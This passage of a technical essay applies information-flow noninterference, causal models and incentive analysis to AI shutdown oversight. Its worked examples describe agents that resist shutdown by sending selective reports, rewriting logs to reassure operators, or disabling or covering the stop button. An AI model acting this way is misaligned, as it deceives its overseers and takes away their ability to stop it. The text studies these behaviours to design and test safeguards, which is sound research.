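| P3, choice left open | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| P3, always shows 0 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| P3, shows x | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| P1, source sees the pad | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| P1, pad hidden from the source | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Ryan and Schneider consider Roscoe's condition extremely effective where it applies, but too strong for the many systems where some nondeterminism is unavoidable. Roscoe and Huang (2013), in *Checking noninterference in Timed CSP*, found it unworkable in a version of CSP that includes time, because many processes there have no deterministic refinement. They proposed replacing "deterministic" with "maximally refined", which allows nondeterminism that no refinement can remove.

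Conditions that cover every refinement can also raise false alarms. In *On Refinement-Closed Security Properties and Nondeterministic Compositions*, Murray and Lowe point out that some refinements of a whole system describe systems that no engineer could build. For example, if a component could be finished in two incompatible ways, a check that compares one behavior from each version can report a violation even though no finished system has both behaviors. They show how to weaken a class of these conditions to avoid such errors.

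Morgan instead changes what counts as a refinement. An ordinary refinement can replace "choose v from T" with "set v to h", where v is visible to the observer and h is hidden, but this reveals h completely. Morgan disallows the replacement because the observer would learn more than from the original program. This keeps useful nondeterminism in the design, but engineers have to check what each refinement step reveals, as well as whether the program still does its job.

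For encryption, Ryan and Schneider suggest handling the unavoidable randomness separately, by arguing outside the model that the key doesn't depend on the rest of the system. An engineer can support that argument by building a key generator that takes no input from the source. An operator's judgment can't be isolated this way, because the operator has to read the agent's reports.

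## Definitions that compare probabilities

Possibilistic definitions don't distinguish an outcome that occurs 99 times in 100 from one that occurs once in a million. If the probabilities of a system's random choices are known, a definition can compare probabilities instead. This detects influences that possibilistic definitions miss. It also accepts some safe programs that fail conditions covering every refinement, such as the version of P1 with a hidden pad.

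### A restrictive machine that leaks

Gray (1991) described a small machine that satisfies McCullough's restrictiveness but still reveals almost everything. The source can enter 0 or 1, and the machine keeps the latest entry as its state. The sink sees only the machine's outputs, which can be 0 or 1 in either state but match the state 95% of the time.

The machine is restrictive because both states can be put in one group. The source's entries never move the machine out of that group, and both outputs are possible from either state. Even so, a sink that guesses the latest entry from a single output is right 95% of the time. If the source repeats an entry while the machine produces three outputs, a sink that goes by the majority is right 99.3% of the time. McCullough had claimed only that restrictiveness blocks "definite channels", which don't depend on inferences from probabilities.

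Gray's remedy, *P-restrictiveness*, adds probabilities to the grouping of states. Write P(a, x, G) for the probability that a machine in state a next performs the event x and ends in group G. If the sink can't see x, then P(a, x, G) counts all the events the sink can't see, because they look alike to the sink. It must be possible to group the states so that:

- an input from the source never moves the machine to a different group;
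- P(a, x, G) = P(b, x, G) for every event x, every group G and any two states a and b in the same group.

The source's entries can move Gray's machine from each state to the other, so both states belong to one group under the first condition. The machine checks for entries in half its steps and produces outputs in the other half, so it outputs 0 with probability 0.475 from state 0 and 0.025 from state 1, which violates the second condition.

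In Gray's other example, a secret reader and a public writer share a file, and the writer must not learn anything about the reader. Constant writing can prevent the reader from ever getting a consistent copy, so the system refuses some write requests at random. It grants about 30% of them during a read and 70% at other times. This design is restrictive, but the writer can infer from the refusals whether anyone is reading. Gray's corrected version grants half of all requests regardless of what the reader does. It is P-restrictive, and the refusals still give the reader a chance to finish.

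P-restrictiveness also rejects some systems that have no interference, because it compares one event at a time. Suppose one state produces an output immediately and another state in the same group takes a hidden step first. The probabilities of the next event then differ, even if the sink has no clock and can't notice the delay. (Gray also proved only a limited result about joining P-restrictive systems.)

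### Comparing traces under every strategy

Another approach leaves out internal states and compares only what the sink sees. Write P(v | s, t) for the probability that the sink's view begins with the trace v when the source follows strategy s and the sink follows strategy t. *Probabilistic noninterference* requires that

P(v | s, t) = P(v | s′, t)

for all source strategies s and s′, every sink strategy t and every trace v. In other words, the source can't change the odds of anything the sink might see.

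Gray (1992) gave an early version based on Goguen and Meseguer's definition, along with a strictly stronger one based on McLean's work. Gray and Syverson (1998), in *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems*, let strategies be random, so a strategy gives the probability of each possible next input after each history. They assume that the sink chooses its inputs using only what it has seen, and that the source and sink make their random choices at each step independently of each other. Without these assumptions, the source could pass messages to the sink outside the system, and a safe system would fail the test.

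O'Neill and colleagues adapted the definition to programs and illustrated it with a program called P4, which takes a number from the source. If the number is even, P4 outputs 0 to the sink with probability 0.99 and 1 with probability 0.01. If the number is odd, it swaps these probabilities. P4 satisfies noninterference under refinement if the random choice is modeled as nondeterministic, but it fails probabilistic noninterference because the source can change the probability of a 0 from 0.99 to 0.01.

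When the pad bits are fair coin flips, P1 fails the new definition if the source sees the pad, because the source can still make every output 0 by copying the pad bit. P1 passes if the pad is hidden from the source, because every output sequence of a given length is then equally likely under every strategy.

| Program | Noninterference under refinement | Probabilistic noninterference |
|---|---|---|
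| P4 | Passes | Fails |
| P1, source sees the pad | Fails | Fails |
| P1, pad hidden from the source | Fails | Passes |

Neither condition implies the other, since P4 passes only the first and the repaired P1 passes only the second.

Gray and Syverson also proved that probabilistic noninterference is equivalent to a condition on knowledge. Before each output, the sink must know the probability of every possible next output from its own history and its knowledge of how the system works, without knowing the source's strategy. For an operator's decisions, this means someone who has followed only the operator's side could state the probability of a stop without knowing which report the agent will send.

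Some papers use the same name for a weaker condition that varies only the secrets present at the start. *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2026) points out that a system can hide its initial secrets and still leak what the source does later. The weaker condition is enough for a program that takes all its inputs at once. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the paper on the LLMbda system for AI agents, also compares inputs: those that look the same to an observer must lead to the same distribution of what the observer sees. (The paper has a separate version that ignores whether a program finishes.)

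### A fair coin can break a possibilistic guarantee

A refinement of P3 that leaks the secret x does so because the finished program uses x to choose its output. Volpano and Smith's *Probabilistic Noninterference in a Concurrent Language* showed that a possibilistic guarantee can fail even when no random choice depends on the secret.

Their example has two threads, which are parts of a program that take turns running. A scheduler decides which thread takes the next step. The secret x is 0 or 1, and the sink sees the final value of y.

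- **Thread A** checks x, waits two more steps if x is 1, and then sets y to 1.
- **Thread B** waits one step and then sets y to 0.

The thread that finishes last determines y. If the model treats the scheduler's choices as nondeterministic, either thread can finish last for any value of x, so the program satisfies possibilistic noninterference.

Suppose the scheduler tosses a fair coin before each step. If x is 0, each thread takes two steps, and y ends as 1 with probability 1/2. If x is 1, thread A takes four steps, and y ends as 1 unless A completes all four before B completes two. That happens only if the coin picks B at most once in the first five tosses, which is true of 6 of the 32 equally likely sequences, so y ends as 1 with probability 13/16. With longer waits, y matches x almost every time.

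Volpano and Smith fix this by running the check of x, and any waiting that follows it, as a single step that the scheduler can't interrupt. Thread A then always takes two steps, and y ends as 1 with probability 1/2 in both cases. The same kind of influence could arise in oversight. If an operator acts on whichever status message arrived last, an agent could affect the decision by working more slowly.

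### Same possible decisions, different odds

Suppose the operator in the report-and-stop example presses stop with probability 0.30 after a full report and 0.02 after a selective one.

| Agent's choice | Stop possible? | Continue possible? | Probability of stop | Probability of continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | Yes | Yes | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Selective report | Yes | Yes | 0.02 | 0.98 |

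The two rows have the same "possible" entries but different probabilities, so the possibilistic test passes and the probabilistic test fails. The two definitions have the same form, and *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) derives the second from the first by replacing a table of what is possible with a table of probabilities.

The possibilistic test checks only whether a probability is zero. If the chance of a stop after a selective report fell from 0.30 to one in a million, the test would still pass. It would fail if the chance then fell to zero, although this second drop matters far less to an operator.

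When the source makes a single choice and the sink sees a single outcome, the exact relation between the two tests has a short proof. Suppose the source has at least two choices, and let O(a) be the finite set of outcomes possible after choice a. An assignment of probabilities gives every outcome in O(a) a positive probability after choice a, and gives all other outcomes zero. Then:

1. *Some* assignment removes the influence exactly when O(a) is the same set for every choice a.
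2. *Every* assignment removes the influence exactly when the same single outcome follows every choice.

To prove the first statement, suppose the sets are all the same and contain n outcomes. Giving each outcome probability 1/n after every choice removes the influence. Conversely, if an assignment gives the same probabilities after every choice, the same outcomes have positive probability each time, so the sets are the same.

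For the second statement, first suppose the sets all contain the same single outcome. That outcome has probability 1 under every assignment, so no assignment creates an influence. Conversely, suppose every assignment removes the influence. By the first statement, the sets are all the same. If they contained two or more outcomes, we could make one outcome more likely after one choice than after another while keeping every probability positive. That assignment would create an influence, so the sets can contain only one outcome.

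Passing the possibilistic test means only that *some* operator with the same possible decisions would be free of the agent's influence, such as one who stops 30% of the time after either report. The actual operator may behave very differently. If we instead require every operator who fits the model to be free of influence, the decision has to be fixed in advance. This is Roscoe's requirement of a deterministic view, applied to a single step.

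The first statement depends on setting the odds separately after each choice. Volpano and Smith's scheduler uses the same coin throughout, and the influence remains unless that coin always lands the same way. With any other coin, thread A is more likely to finish last when it has more steps to take.

### When a possibilistic proof is enough

Possibilistic proofs are easier to automate, so it is useful to know when they also settle the question of probabilities. Hoang, McIver and colleagues (2014), in *Abstractions of non-interference security*, compare a program with a specification of what an observer may learn. They proved that if the two match possibilistically, they also match in their probabilities, under these conditions:

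- All the hidden values are equally likely at the start.
- Both the program and the specification use a restricted set of commands, which keep the remaining candidates for the hidden values equally likely after anything the observer sees.
- Neither one changes the hidden values it starts with.
- In at least one of them, different results leave the observer with sets of candidates that don't overlap.

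The second condition excludes, for example, a program that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to show the observer 0 or a hidden number h, where h is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. An observer who sees 0 can't rule out any value of h, but h is now 0 with probability 1/2, and 1 or 2 with probability 1/4 each.

Another pair of programs shows why the third condition matters. Both set h to 0, 1 or 2 and then show whether h is odd. The first picks each value with equal probability. The second tosses two coins, sets h to 1 if they differ, and otherwise picks 0 or 2. The programs match possibilistically, but h is 1 with probability 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second.

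Many cryptographic protocols, including one for looking up a database entry without revealing which entry, meet all four conditions. Their designers can make the hidden values equally likely by generating them at random. Nobody can design an operator's judgment this way, so a possibilistic proof about the operator doesn't become a probabilistic one.

In *Noninterfering Schedulers*, Popescu, Hölzl and Nipkow instead put the condition on the scheduler, which must satisfy a probabilistic version of Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference. Under such a scheduler, every multi-threaded program that is possibilistically noninterfering in the paper's sense is also probabilistically noninterfering.

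### Setting a tolerance

Gray and Syverson accept the objection that real systems can't achieve the exact equality that probabilistic noninterference requires. They present their definition as an ideal, because real systems are too complex to be perfectly secure and still do their jobs.

Aldini, Bravetti and colleagues give the example of a cash machine in *Two Formal Approaches for Approximating Noninterference Properties*. A thief who tries a random PIN might guess correctly, so the machine's response necessarily depends on the secret PIN. With 10,000 possible PINs this dependence is tiny, but the cash machine still fails an exact definition, just as P4 does.

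A definition with a tolerance can separate the two. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For distributions P and Q over views, it is half the sum of |P(v) − Q(v)| over all views v. *Approximate noninterference* with tolerance ε requires that, for every sink strategy, any two source strategies produce view distributions at most ε apart. Setting ε to 0 gives the exact definition.

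| System | What changes | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| P4 | Even or odd number | 0.98 |
| Gray's machine, one output | Latest entry | 0.90 |
| Thread program, fair coin | Secret x | 0.31 |
| Operator's decision | Full or selective report | 0.28 |
| Cash machine, one random guess | Correct PIN | 0.0002 |

Aldini and colleagues use a slightly different measure, the largest gap in the probability of any single result. For the cash machine, that gap is 1 in 10,000. Total variation is twice as large in this example because an event can combine several results, such as "the first PIN gives cash or the second sets off the alarm". The measures agree when there are only two possible results, but small gaps across many results can add up to a large total variation. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) also defines probabilistic noninterference as a quantity,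 the worst-case difference in output probabilities when only the source's inputs differ.

For the stop button, ε limits how much the agent's choice of report can change the probability of a stop. However, a small absolute change can be a large proportional one. If an operator stops the agent after 2% of full reports and never after selective ones, the distance is only 0.02, but the agent can avoid every stop by reporting selectively. A designer therefore has to choose ε with the normal rate of stops in mind, or measure the influence separately in cases where a well-informed operator would stop.

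### How small gaps add up

A small difference in probability that is hard to notice in one decision can become obvious over many. Suppose an operator stops with probability 0.50 after one kind of report and 0.51 after another, and each decision is independent. Over n reports of each kind, the expected numbers of stops differ by 0.01n, while the standard deviation of each count is about 0.5√n. The difference is therefore about 0.02√n standard deviations.

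| Decisions | Expected stops at 0.50 | Expected stops at 0.51 | Gap in standard deviations | Total variation distance for the whole record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 50 | 51 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,100 | 2 | 0.68 |

Aldini and colleagues work out how well an observer can use such a gap. Suppose a result has probability p under one behavior and p + ε under another, and the observer picks whichever is closer to the frequency seen in n trials. The chance of being right is roughly the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than

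ε√n / (2√(p(1 − p)))

standard deviations above its mean. In their example, p is 7/12 and ε is 1/12, and the observer is right about 60% of the time after 9 trials and 84% after 144. For probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51, the observer is right about 54% of the time after 100 trials and 84% after 10,000. Halving the gap means that the observer needs about four times as many trials for the same accuracy.

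This calculation measures what an observer can learn, which matters for secrecy and testing. In oversight, the number of prevented stops matters too. An agent that lowers the chance of a stop from 0.51 to 0.50 prevents about 100 stops in 10,000 decisions, even if nobody detects the pattern. The effect is much greater when the gap is larger. If the chance of a stop is 0.30 with full reports and 0.02 with selective ones, an agent that needs to get through ten independent decisions without a stop succeeds about 3% of the time with full reports and 82% of the time with selective ones.

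A specification therefore has to include the number of decisions its tolerance covers. If the gap at each decision is at most ε, whatever happened before, then the total variation distance over n decisions is at most nε. For this bound alone to guarantee a total of at most 0.05 over 10,000 decisions, the gap at each decision must be at most 0.000005.

### When the odds are uncertain

A second objection is that nobody may know the probabilities, but rough bounds can be enough to check a tolerance. Suppose a designer knows only that the operator stops with probability between 0.25 and 0.35 after a full report, and between 0.01 and 0.05 after a selective one. The gap is then between 0.20 and 0.34. The system fails a tolerance of 0.10 and passes one of 0.40, but checking a tolerance of 0.30 would require better estimates.

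If the designer knows only that both decisions are possible after either report, the gap could be anything from 0 to almost 1, so no tolerance below 1 is guaranteed to hold. Even ranges based on the operator's past decisions may no longer hold if the agent learns to write different reports.

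## No influence, no causal effect and no incentive

Records of past decisions show how often an operator stopped the agent after each kind of report, but not what the operator would have done if the agent had sent the other report on the same task. Probabilistic noninterference concerns the second question, which is causal. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* proves that a system has probabilistic interference exactly when the source's inputs have a causal effect on the sink's outputs.

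Many proposals for safe AI are instead about whether the agent has an incentive to influence people, or intends to. An agent can influence people without having an incentive or intending to, and it can stand to gain from an effect it cannot produce.

### From a machine to a causal model

The proof uses Judea Pearl's account of causation. A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables and chance. To *intervene* on a variable is to replace its equation with a fixed value and leave the other equations unchanged. We write do(x) for setting a variable to x. One variable has a *causal effect* on another if two interventions on the first give the second different probability distributions.

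The translation starts from a machine whose outputs depend on its current state, and builds a causal model of the machine together with its users:

1. For every time step, create five variables: the machine's state, the source's input, the sink's input, what the source sees and what the sink sees.
2. Copy the equations for the state from the machine, so that the current state and the two inputs fix the probabilities of the next state.
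3. Copy the equations for what each party sees, which depend only on the current state.
4. Let both inputs depend on everything that either party has seen so far, and on background variables that represent the users. Nobody needs to know what these equations are.

Now set all the inputs from outside, the source's to a sequence h and the sink's to a sequence ℓ. This deletes the equations from step 4, and only the machine's own equations remain. The probability of any sequence of states is then the product of the machine's transition probabilities. Adding up the state sequences that show the sink a particular trace v gives

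P(v | do(h, ℓ)) = Q(v | h, ℓ),

where Q(v | h, ℓ) is the probability that the machine shows the sink v when it receives those inputs. Interference means that, for some ℓ and v, the right-hand side differs between two source sequences h and h′. A causal effect means that the left-hand side does. The two conditions are therefore the same, and researchers can look for interference with randomized experiments, within limits that the same paper proves.

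The theorem covers the version of probabilistic noninterference that compares fixed inputs. P1, the xor program whose source sees the pad, passes that version if the pad bits are fair coin flips, but it fails the strategy-based one. To cover strategies, the intervention has to replace the source's whole rule for choosing inputs. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls replacing a variable's equation with a new one a *soft intervention*. Strategy-based noninterference requires that no soft intervention on the source's rule changes the distribution of what the sink sees, with the sink's strategy held fixed.

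### Seeing a report and setting a report

Step 4 is the reason for setting inputs from outside. The agent's report and the operator's behavior can share causes, such as the task itself, and each party reacts to what it has already seen. Comparing past runs that had full reports with those that had selective ones will pick up these connections along with any effect the report has on the operator.

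Suppose half of all tasks are risky and half are routine. The agent sends full reports on 90% of risky tasks and 10% of routine ones, and selective reports on the rest. The operator never opens the reports but watches the work directly, and stops 50% of risky tasks and 10% of routine ones. The operator therefore stops 46% of tasks with full reports (0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.10) and 14% of tasks with selective ones. But if someone made the agent send full reports on every task, the operator would stop 30% of tasks, the same share as if every report were selective.

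A comparison of past runs can also hide a real effect, which is worse for safety. Suppose another operator does read the reports. On risky tasks, this operator stops with probability 0.50 after a full report and 0.10 after a selective one. On routine tasks, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.02. If the agent sends selective reports on every risky task and full reports on every routine one, a stop follows 10% of reports of either kind, so the choice of report appears to make no difference.

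| | Stops seen after full reports | Stops seen after selective reports | Stops if every report were full | Stops if every report were selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator ignores reports | 46% | 14% | 30% | 30% |
| Operator reads reports | 10% | 10% | 30% | 6% |

*Statistical and Causal Robustness for Causal Null Hypothesis Tests* (2023) gives a linear version of the second case. One variable affects another with a coefficient of 2, but a hidden common cause contributes −2, so their correlation is zero after adjusting for the observed variables.

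The same confusion has caused disputes about *differential privacy*, a rule for publishing statistics under which changing one person's entry in a database may change the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, imagine Ada and her son Byron joining a survey about a genetic disease. Byron's entry carries information about Ada, so the published result can reveal more about her health than the rule seems to allow. But if a scientist could give Byron the disease on the toss of a coin, nothing about Ada would change. The rule limits the effect of each entry, while an observer may still infer more from how the entries are related. With a factor of 1, differential privacy is the same as noninterference. (A limit on factors also catches an operator whose stop rate falls from 2% to zero, which a tolerance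 on total variation distance can miss.)

Tschantz and colleagues point out that interventions also have the advantage of making sense for events that never happen. If an agent never sends a full report, the probability of a stop given a full report is undefined, but the probability of a stop if someone made the agent send one is still defined.

Even in simple systems, how much one part helps predict another can differ widely from how much it affects it. In *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, Lizier and Prokopenko (2008) studied a row of cells that repeatedly update according to their own states and their neighbors'. Once a cell's own past was known, its neighbor's state added 0.08 bits on average to a prediction of the cell's next state, while their measure of the neighbor's causal effect was 0.52 bits. Much of the row repeats a regular pattern, so a cell's past already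 predicts its future, but changing the neighbor would break the pattern. Similarly, an agent that sends the same reassuring report every day could be keeping itself running without making the operator's decisions any easier to predict.

### When two effects cancel

Suppose the agent can rewrite its activity log in friendlier language. Rewriting always reassures the operator and always trips an alarm that detects edits to the log.

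| Operator reassured? | Alarm? | Probability of stop |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.30 |
| Yes | No | 0.10 |
| No | Yes | 0.50 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.30 |

Rewriting the log moves the operator from the first row to the last. Reassurance lowers the probability of a stop by 0.20 and the alarm raises it by 0.20, so the total effect is zero. The system satisfies probabilistic noninterference if the sink is only the operator's decision, but not if it also includes the alarm, because the agent determines whether the operator sees one. Whether the definition can detect influences that cancel therefore depends on the choice of sink.

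The balance is also fragile. If an engineer turns off the alarm, rewriting the log lowers the probability of a stop from 0.30 to 0.10, even though the agent and the operator behave as before.

The standard example of cancelling paths comes from Hesslow in 1976, and *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) puts it into equations. Birth control pills can affect the risk of thrombosis directly. They also prevent pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. If X stands for the pill, Z for pregnancy and Y for thrombosis, a linear model has

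Z = αX and Y = βZ − γX, so Y = (αβ − γ)X.

When γ equals αβ, the pill has no total effect on thrombosis. Data on pregnancy would not reveal the two paths either, because the same pattern of dependence fits a model in which the pill and thrombosis both affect pregnancy but not each other.

Methods that infer causes from data often assume *faithfulness*, which rules out effects that cancel exactly along different causal paths. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a stronger assumption that also rules out near-cancellations, since one can't distinguish a weak dependence from none in a small sample. In nature, two unrelated paths would seldom cancel exactly. The assumption is less safe for a trained agent, because a penalty for any change in the stop rate could teach it to pair each reassuring action with one that raises suspicion.

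### Effect, incentive and intent

Whether an agent has a reason to influence something depends on its goals, which are not part of the definition of noninterference. A *causal influence diagram* includes the agent's goals. It is a graph of a causal model in which one variable is the agent's decision and another is its *utility*, the score it tries to maximize. An arrow runs from each variable to those that directly depend on it.

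Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to define a *control incentive* (in full, an "instrumental control incentive"). Write X_d for the value that a variable X would take if the agent made decision d. Write U(X_d) for the agent's utility if X took that value while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. There is a control incentive on X if, under every policy that maximizes expected utility, some decision d gives

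E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

where both averages take account of what the agent observes before deciding.

For example, an agent might score 10 if its run continues and 0 if the operator stops it. If the operator stops the run with probability 0.30 after a full report and 0.02 after a selective one, the selective report is optimal and scores 9.8 on average. If the agent still sent the selective report but the operator decided as if it were full, the average would be 7. Because these averages differ, the agent has a control incentive on the operator's decision.

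By the same test, the agent in the rewritten-log example has no control incentive on the stop, because it scores 7 on average whether or not it rewrites the log. But it does have a control incentive on the operator's reassurance. Its score would drop to 5 if it rewrote the log and the operator were not reassured, and rise to 9 if it left the log alone and the operator were reassured. An audit that looked only for incentives on the final decision would miss the second incentive.

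Everitt and colleagues also prove a criterion that needs no numbers. A diagram allows a control incentive on X only if it has a path of arrows from the decision to X and on to the utility. Otherwise, either the decision can't change X or changing X can't change the utility. A path shows only that some choice of equations would create an incentive.

Suppose the agent runs on a sealed computer and the operator stops 30% of runs regardless of what it does. The system satisfies noninterference, but the agent scores 10 for an uninterrupted run and 0 for a stopped one. If it could choose how the operator decides, its average score would rise from 7 to 10, so the stop has what Everitt and colleagues call positive *value of control*. The agent has no control incentive, however, because no path leads from its decision to the stop.

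*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains this narrower use of "incentive" with a chess program that would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation but may have no way to cause it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) restricts the term to variables the agent can influence because an incentive should help to predict behavior. The sealed agent still has an incentive to avoid being stopped in the everyday sense that it would benefit. If someone later connects the computer to the operator's inbox, this creates a causal path, and the agent can acquire a control incentive without any change to its goals.

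Intent concerns the reason for a choice. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from a simple test. An agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

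By this test, the agent that scores 10 for an uninterrupted run intends to avoid the stop, since a full report would be just as good if the operator were certain to respond in the same way. Ward and colleagues' full definition restricts the intent to runs where the report makes a difference. If every operator who stops after a selective report would also have stopped after a full one, that is 28 runs in 100. An agent that scores only for brevity may send the same selective reports with the same effect on the operator, but it has no incentive or intent to avoid a stop. (An agent designed to be indifferent to shutdown can interfere in this way too.)

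Intent also depends on what the agent believes, so it can be present without an effect, or absent despite an incentive.

| Agent | Affects the stop? | Would gain from controlling it? | Control incentive? | Intends to avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for uninterrupted runs, reports selectively to avoid a stop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same score, but sealed off and aware of it | No | Yes | No | No |
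| Same score, wrongly believes the operator reads its reports | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scores for uninterrupted runs and brevity, wrongly believes nobody reads its reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scores only for brevity | Yes | No | No | No |

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, it is a cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. The third agent meets that condition, although its model is wrong.

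Other definitions of intent give different answers. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) adapts one from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, which requires the outcome to be the best possible under the agent's action. Ward and colleagues object to this definition using the example of a recommendation algorithm that scores when a user keeps watching, and scores highest when the user falls asleep with the app open. Under the definition, the algorithm intends the user to keep watching only when the user falls asleep, which the algorithm can't influence.

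Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioral test of intent, in which a tester guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent acts differently. When a user asked GPT-4 about taking aspirin for a suspected heart attack, it urged the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user help. But the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. For the stop button, a tester could guarantee that the run will continue and see whether the agent's reports become fuller, but the guarantee might change the reports for some other reason.

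### Every strategy or one policy

Security definitions cover every strategy the source might follow, whereas most proposals for safe AI constrain the one policy the agent has. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, consider a chatbot that is rewarded for the time a person spends talking to it. It can manipulate the person's decision to end the conversation, and it can disobey a request to shut down. Carey and Everitt call a policy "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

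- The agent shuts down whenever the person asks.
- The agent ensures that the person asks whenever shutting down would be better for the person than continuing.
- Shutting the agent down never leaves the person worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline.

A chatbot that neither manipulates nor disobeys can pass. The system as a whole still fails noninterference, because the chatbot could have manipulated the person, which would have changed the person's request.

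A guarantee that covers every strategy still holds if the agent is retrained or an attacker takes control of it, and it requires no knowledge of the agent's goals. However, as with the original definition, it also prevents honest reports from affecting the operator's decision. A guarantee about one policy allows honest reports to affect the decision, but it doesn't cover the agent after an update changes that policy. Carey and Everitt add that their condition holds only for a particular person and interaction, so a new operator can also invalidate it.

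A claim that a policy has no influence requires a baseline policy for comparison, such as always sending full reports. If the agent sends a selective report with probability p, independently of the task, the probability of a stop is 0.30 − 0.28p. An agent that is selective once in 100 reports therefore lowers the probability of a stop by 0.0028 compared with that baseline. The difference in stop probability between the two reports is 0.28 whatever the agent does, and no policy that chooses between them can have a larger effect. The figure of 0.0028 is useful only if someone can establish p and keep it low, especially on tasks where the operator would otherwise stop.

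Even a condition on one policy may need to cover events that the policy prevents. Under Carey and Everitt's definition, an obedient agent must shut down with certainty when an intervention sets the person's request to "shut down". Their weaker version requires only that the agent never ignore a request that actually occurs, so an agent that prevented all requests would satisfy it.

A control incentive exists only if the inequality holds for every optimal policy, so a single exception removes it. Suppose an agent can score 10 by finishing early, whether or not the operator then stops it. It can also score 10 by working longer and sending a selective report that always prevents a stop. Finishing early doesn't depend on the operator's decision, so there is no control incentive, yet training might still produce the agent that prevents the stop. Removing the path from the decision to the stop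 gives a stronger guarantee, because the proof of that criterion applies to every policy, optimal or not.

An agent's effect depends on its surroundings as well as its policy. Tschantz and colleagues show that a limit on the effect of one person's entry is weaker if it has to hold only for the actual distribution of everyone else's entries. For instance, a database might publish the xor of two people's bits. If the second person's bit is a fair coin flip, setting the first bit has no effect on the probability of either result. But if the second bit is always 0, the published result is the first person's bit. Similarly, an agent may have no effect on the operators it works with today but a large effect on their replacements.

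## Indifference to being shut down

A designer can guard the stop button or try to give the agent no reason to touch it. *Shutdown indifference* means that, given its preferences, an agent gains nothing by making its own shutdown more or less likely. To compare the proposals with noninterference, we can treat the agent's action as the source and whether anyone presses the button as the sink.

### Compensating the agent for a shutdown

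*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) gave an early version of indifference to being shut down. In its motivating scenario, a person keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before defecting. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's utility function so that it values being blown up as highly as carrying on. The designer can do this without understanding the AI's other goals.

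Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, put the idea into a model with three steps. The agent takes an action a, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent takes a final action, such as shutting down. Write N for the agent's normal utility and S for a utility that rewards shutting down. The agent's actual utility U is then

U = N if nobody presses the button, and U = S + f(a) if somebody does,

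where f(a) is a compensation that depends on the action:

f(a) = E[N | not pressed; a] − E[S | pressed; a].

The first term is the average of N over the runs in which nobody presses the button after action a. It pays the agent what it would have expected from continuing. The second term takes away what it expects from shutting down. As a result, the agent expects the same utility whether or not somebody presses the button, and

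E[U; a] = E[N | not pressed; a].

The probability of a press no longer appears in the formula.

Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it continues running and 0 if it is shut down. The programmers press the shutdown button with probability 0.4, and the agent can disable the button, which lowers its utility by 1. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 = 6 if it leaves the button alone and 10 − 1 = 9 if it disables it, so it disables the button. If 10 is added to the agent's utility when it is shut down, leaving the button alone yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10. Disabling it still yields 9, so the agent leaves it alone.

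A fixed compensation c would also work here, within limits. Leaving the button alone is then worth 6 + 0.4c, so the agent disables the button if c is below 7.5. If it can press its own button at a loss of 1, it does so when c − 1 is greater than 6 + 0.4c, that is, when c is above about 11.7. If the loss from either kind of tampering is only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.75 and about 10.2. Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent will accept a loss to prevent a press if the compensation is too low, or to cause one if it is too high. A fixed compensation can also become outdated. If the agent wins a lottery, continuing becomes worth more, so the formula recalculates the compensation for each action.

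### Influence that costs nothing

Now suppose the agent can run a small cleanup job that adds 0.01 to the value of continuing. The job has a side effect on the programmers' screen. In one version it covers the button, so the probability of a press falls from 0.4 to 0. In another it sets off an alarm, and the probability rises to 0.9.

| Action | Probability of a press | Value to the plain agent | Value to the indifferent agent |
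|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.4 | 6 | 10 |
| Disable the button | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Run the job that covers the button | 0 | 10.01 | 10.01 |
| Run the job that sets off the alarm | 0.9 | 1.001 | 10.01 |

The indifferent agent runs either job to gain 0.01. Covering the button makes a press impossible, which violates both possibilistic and probabilistic noninterference. Setting off the alarm leaves both outcomes possible, so it violates only the probabilistic definition, with a total variation distance of 0.5. Shutdown indifference therefore does not imply noninterference under either definition.

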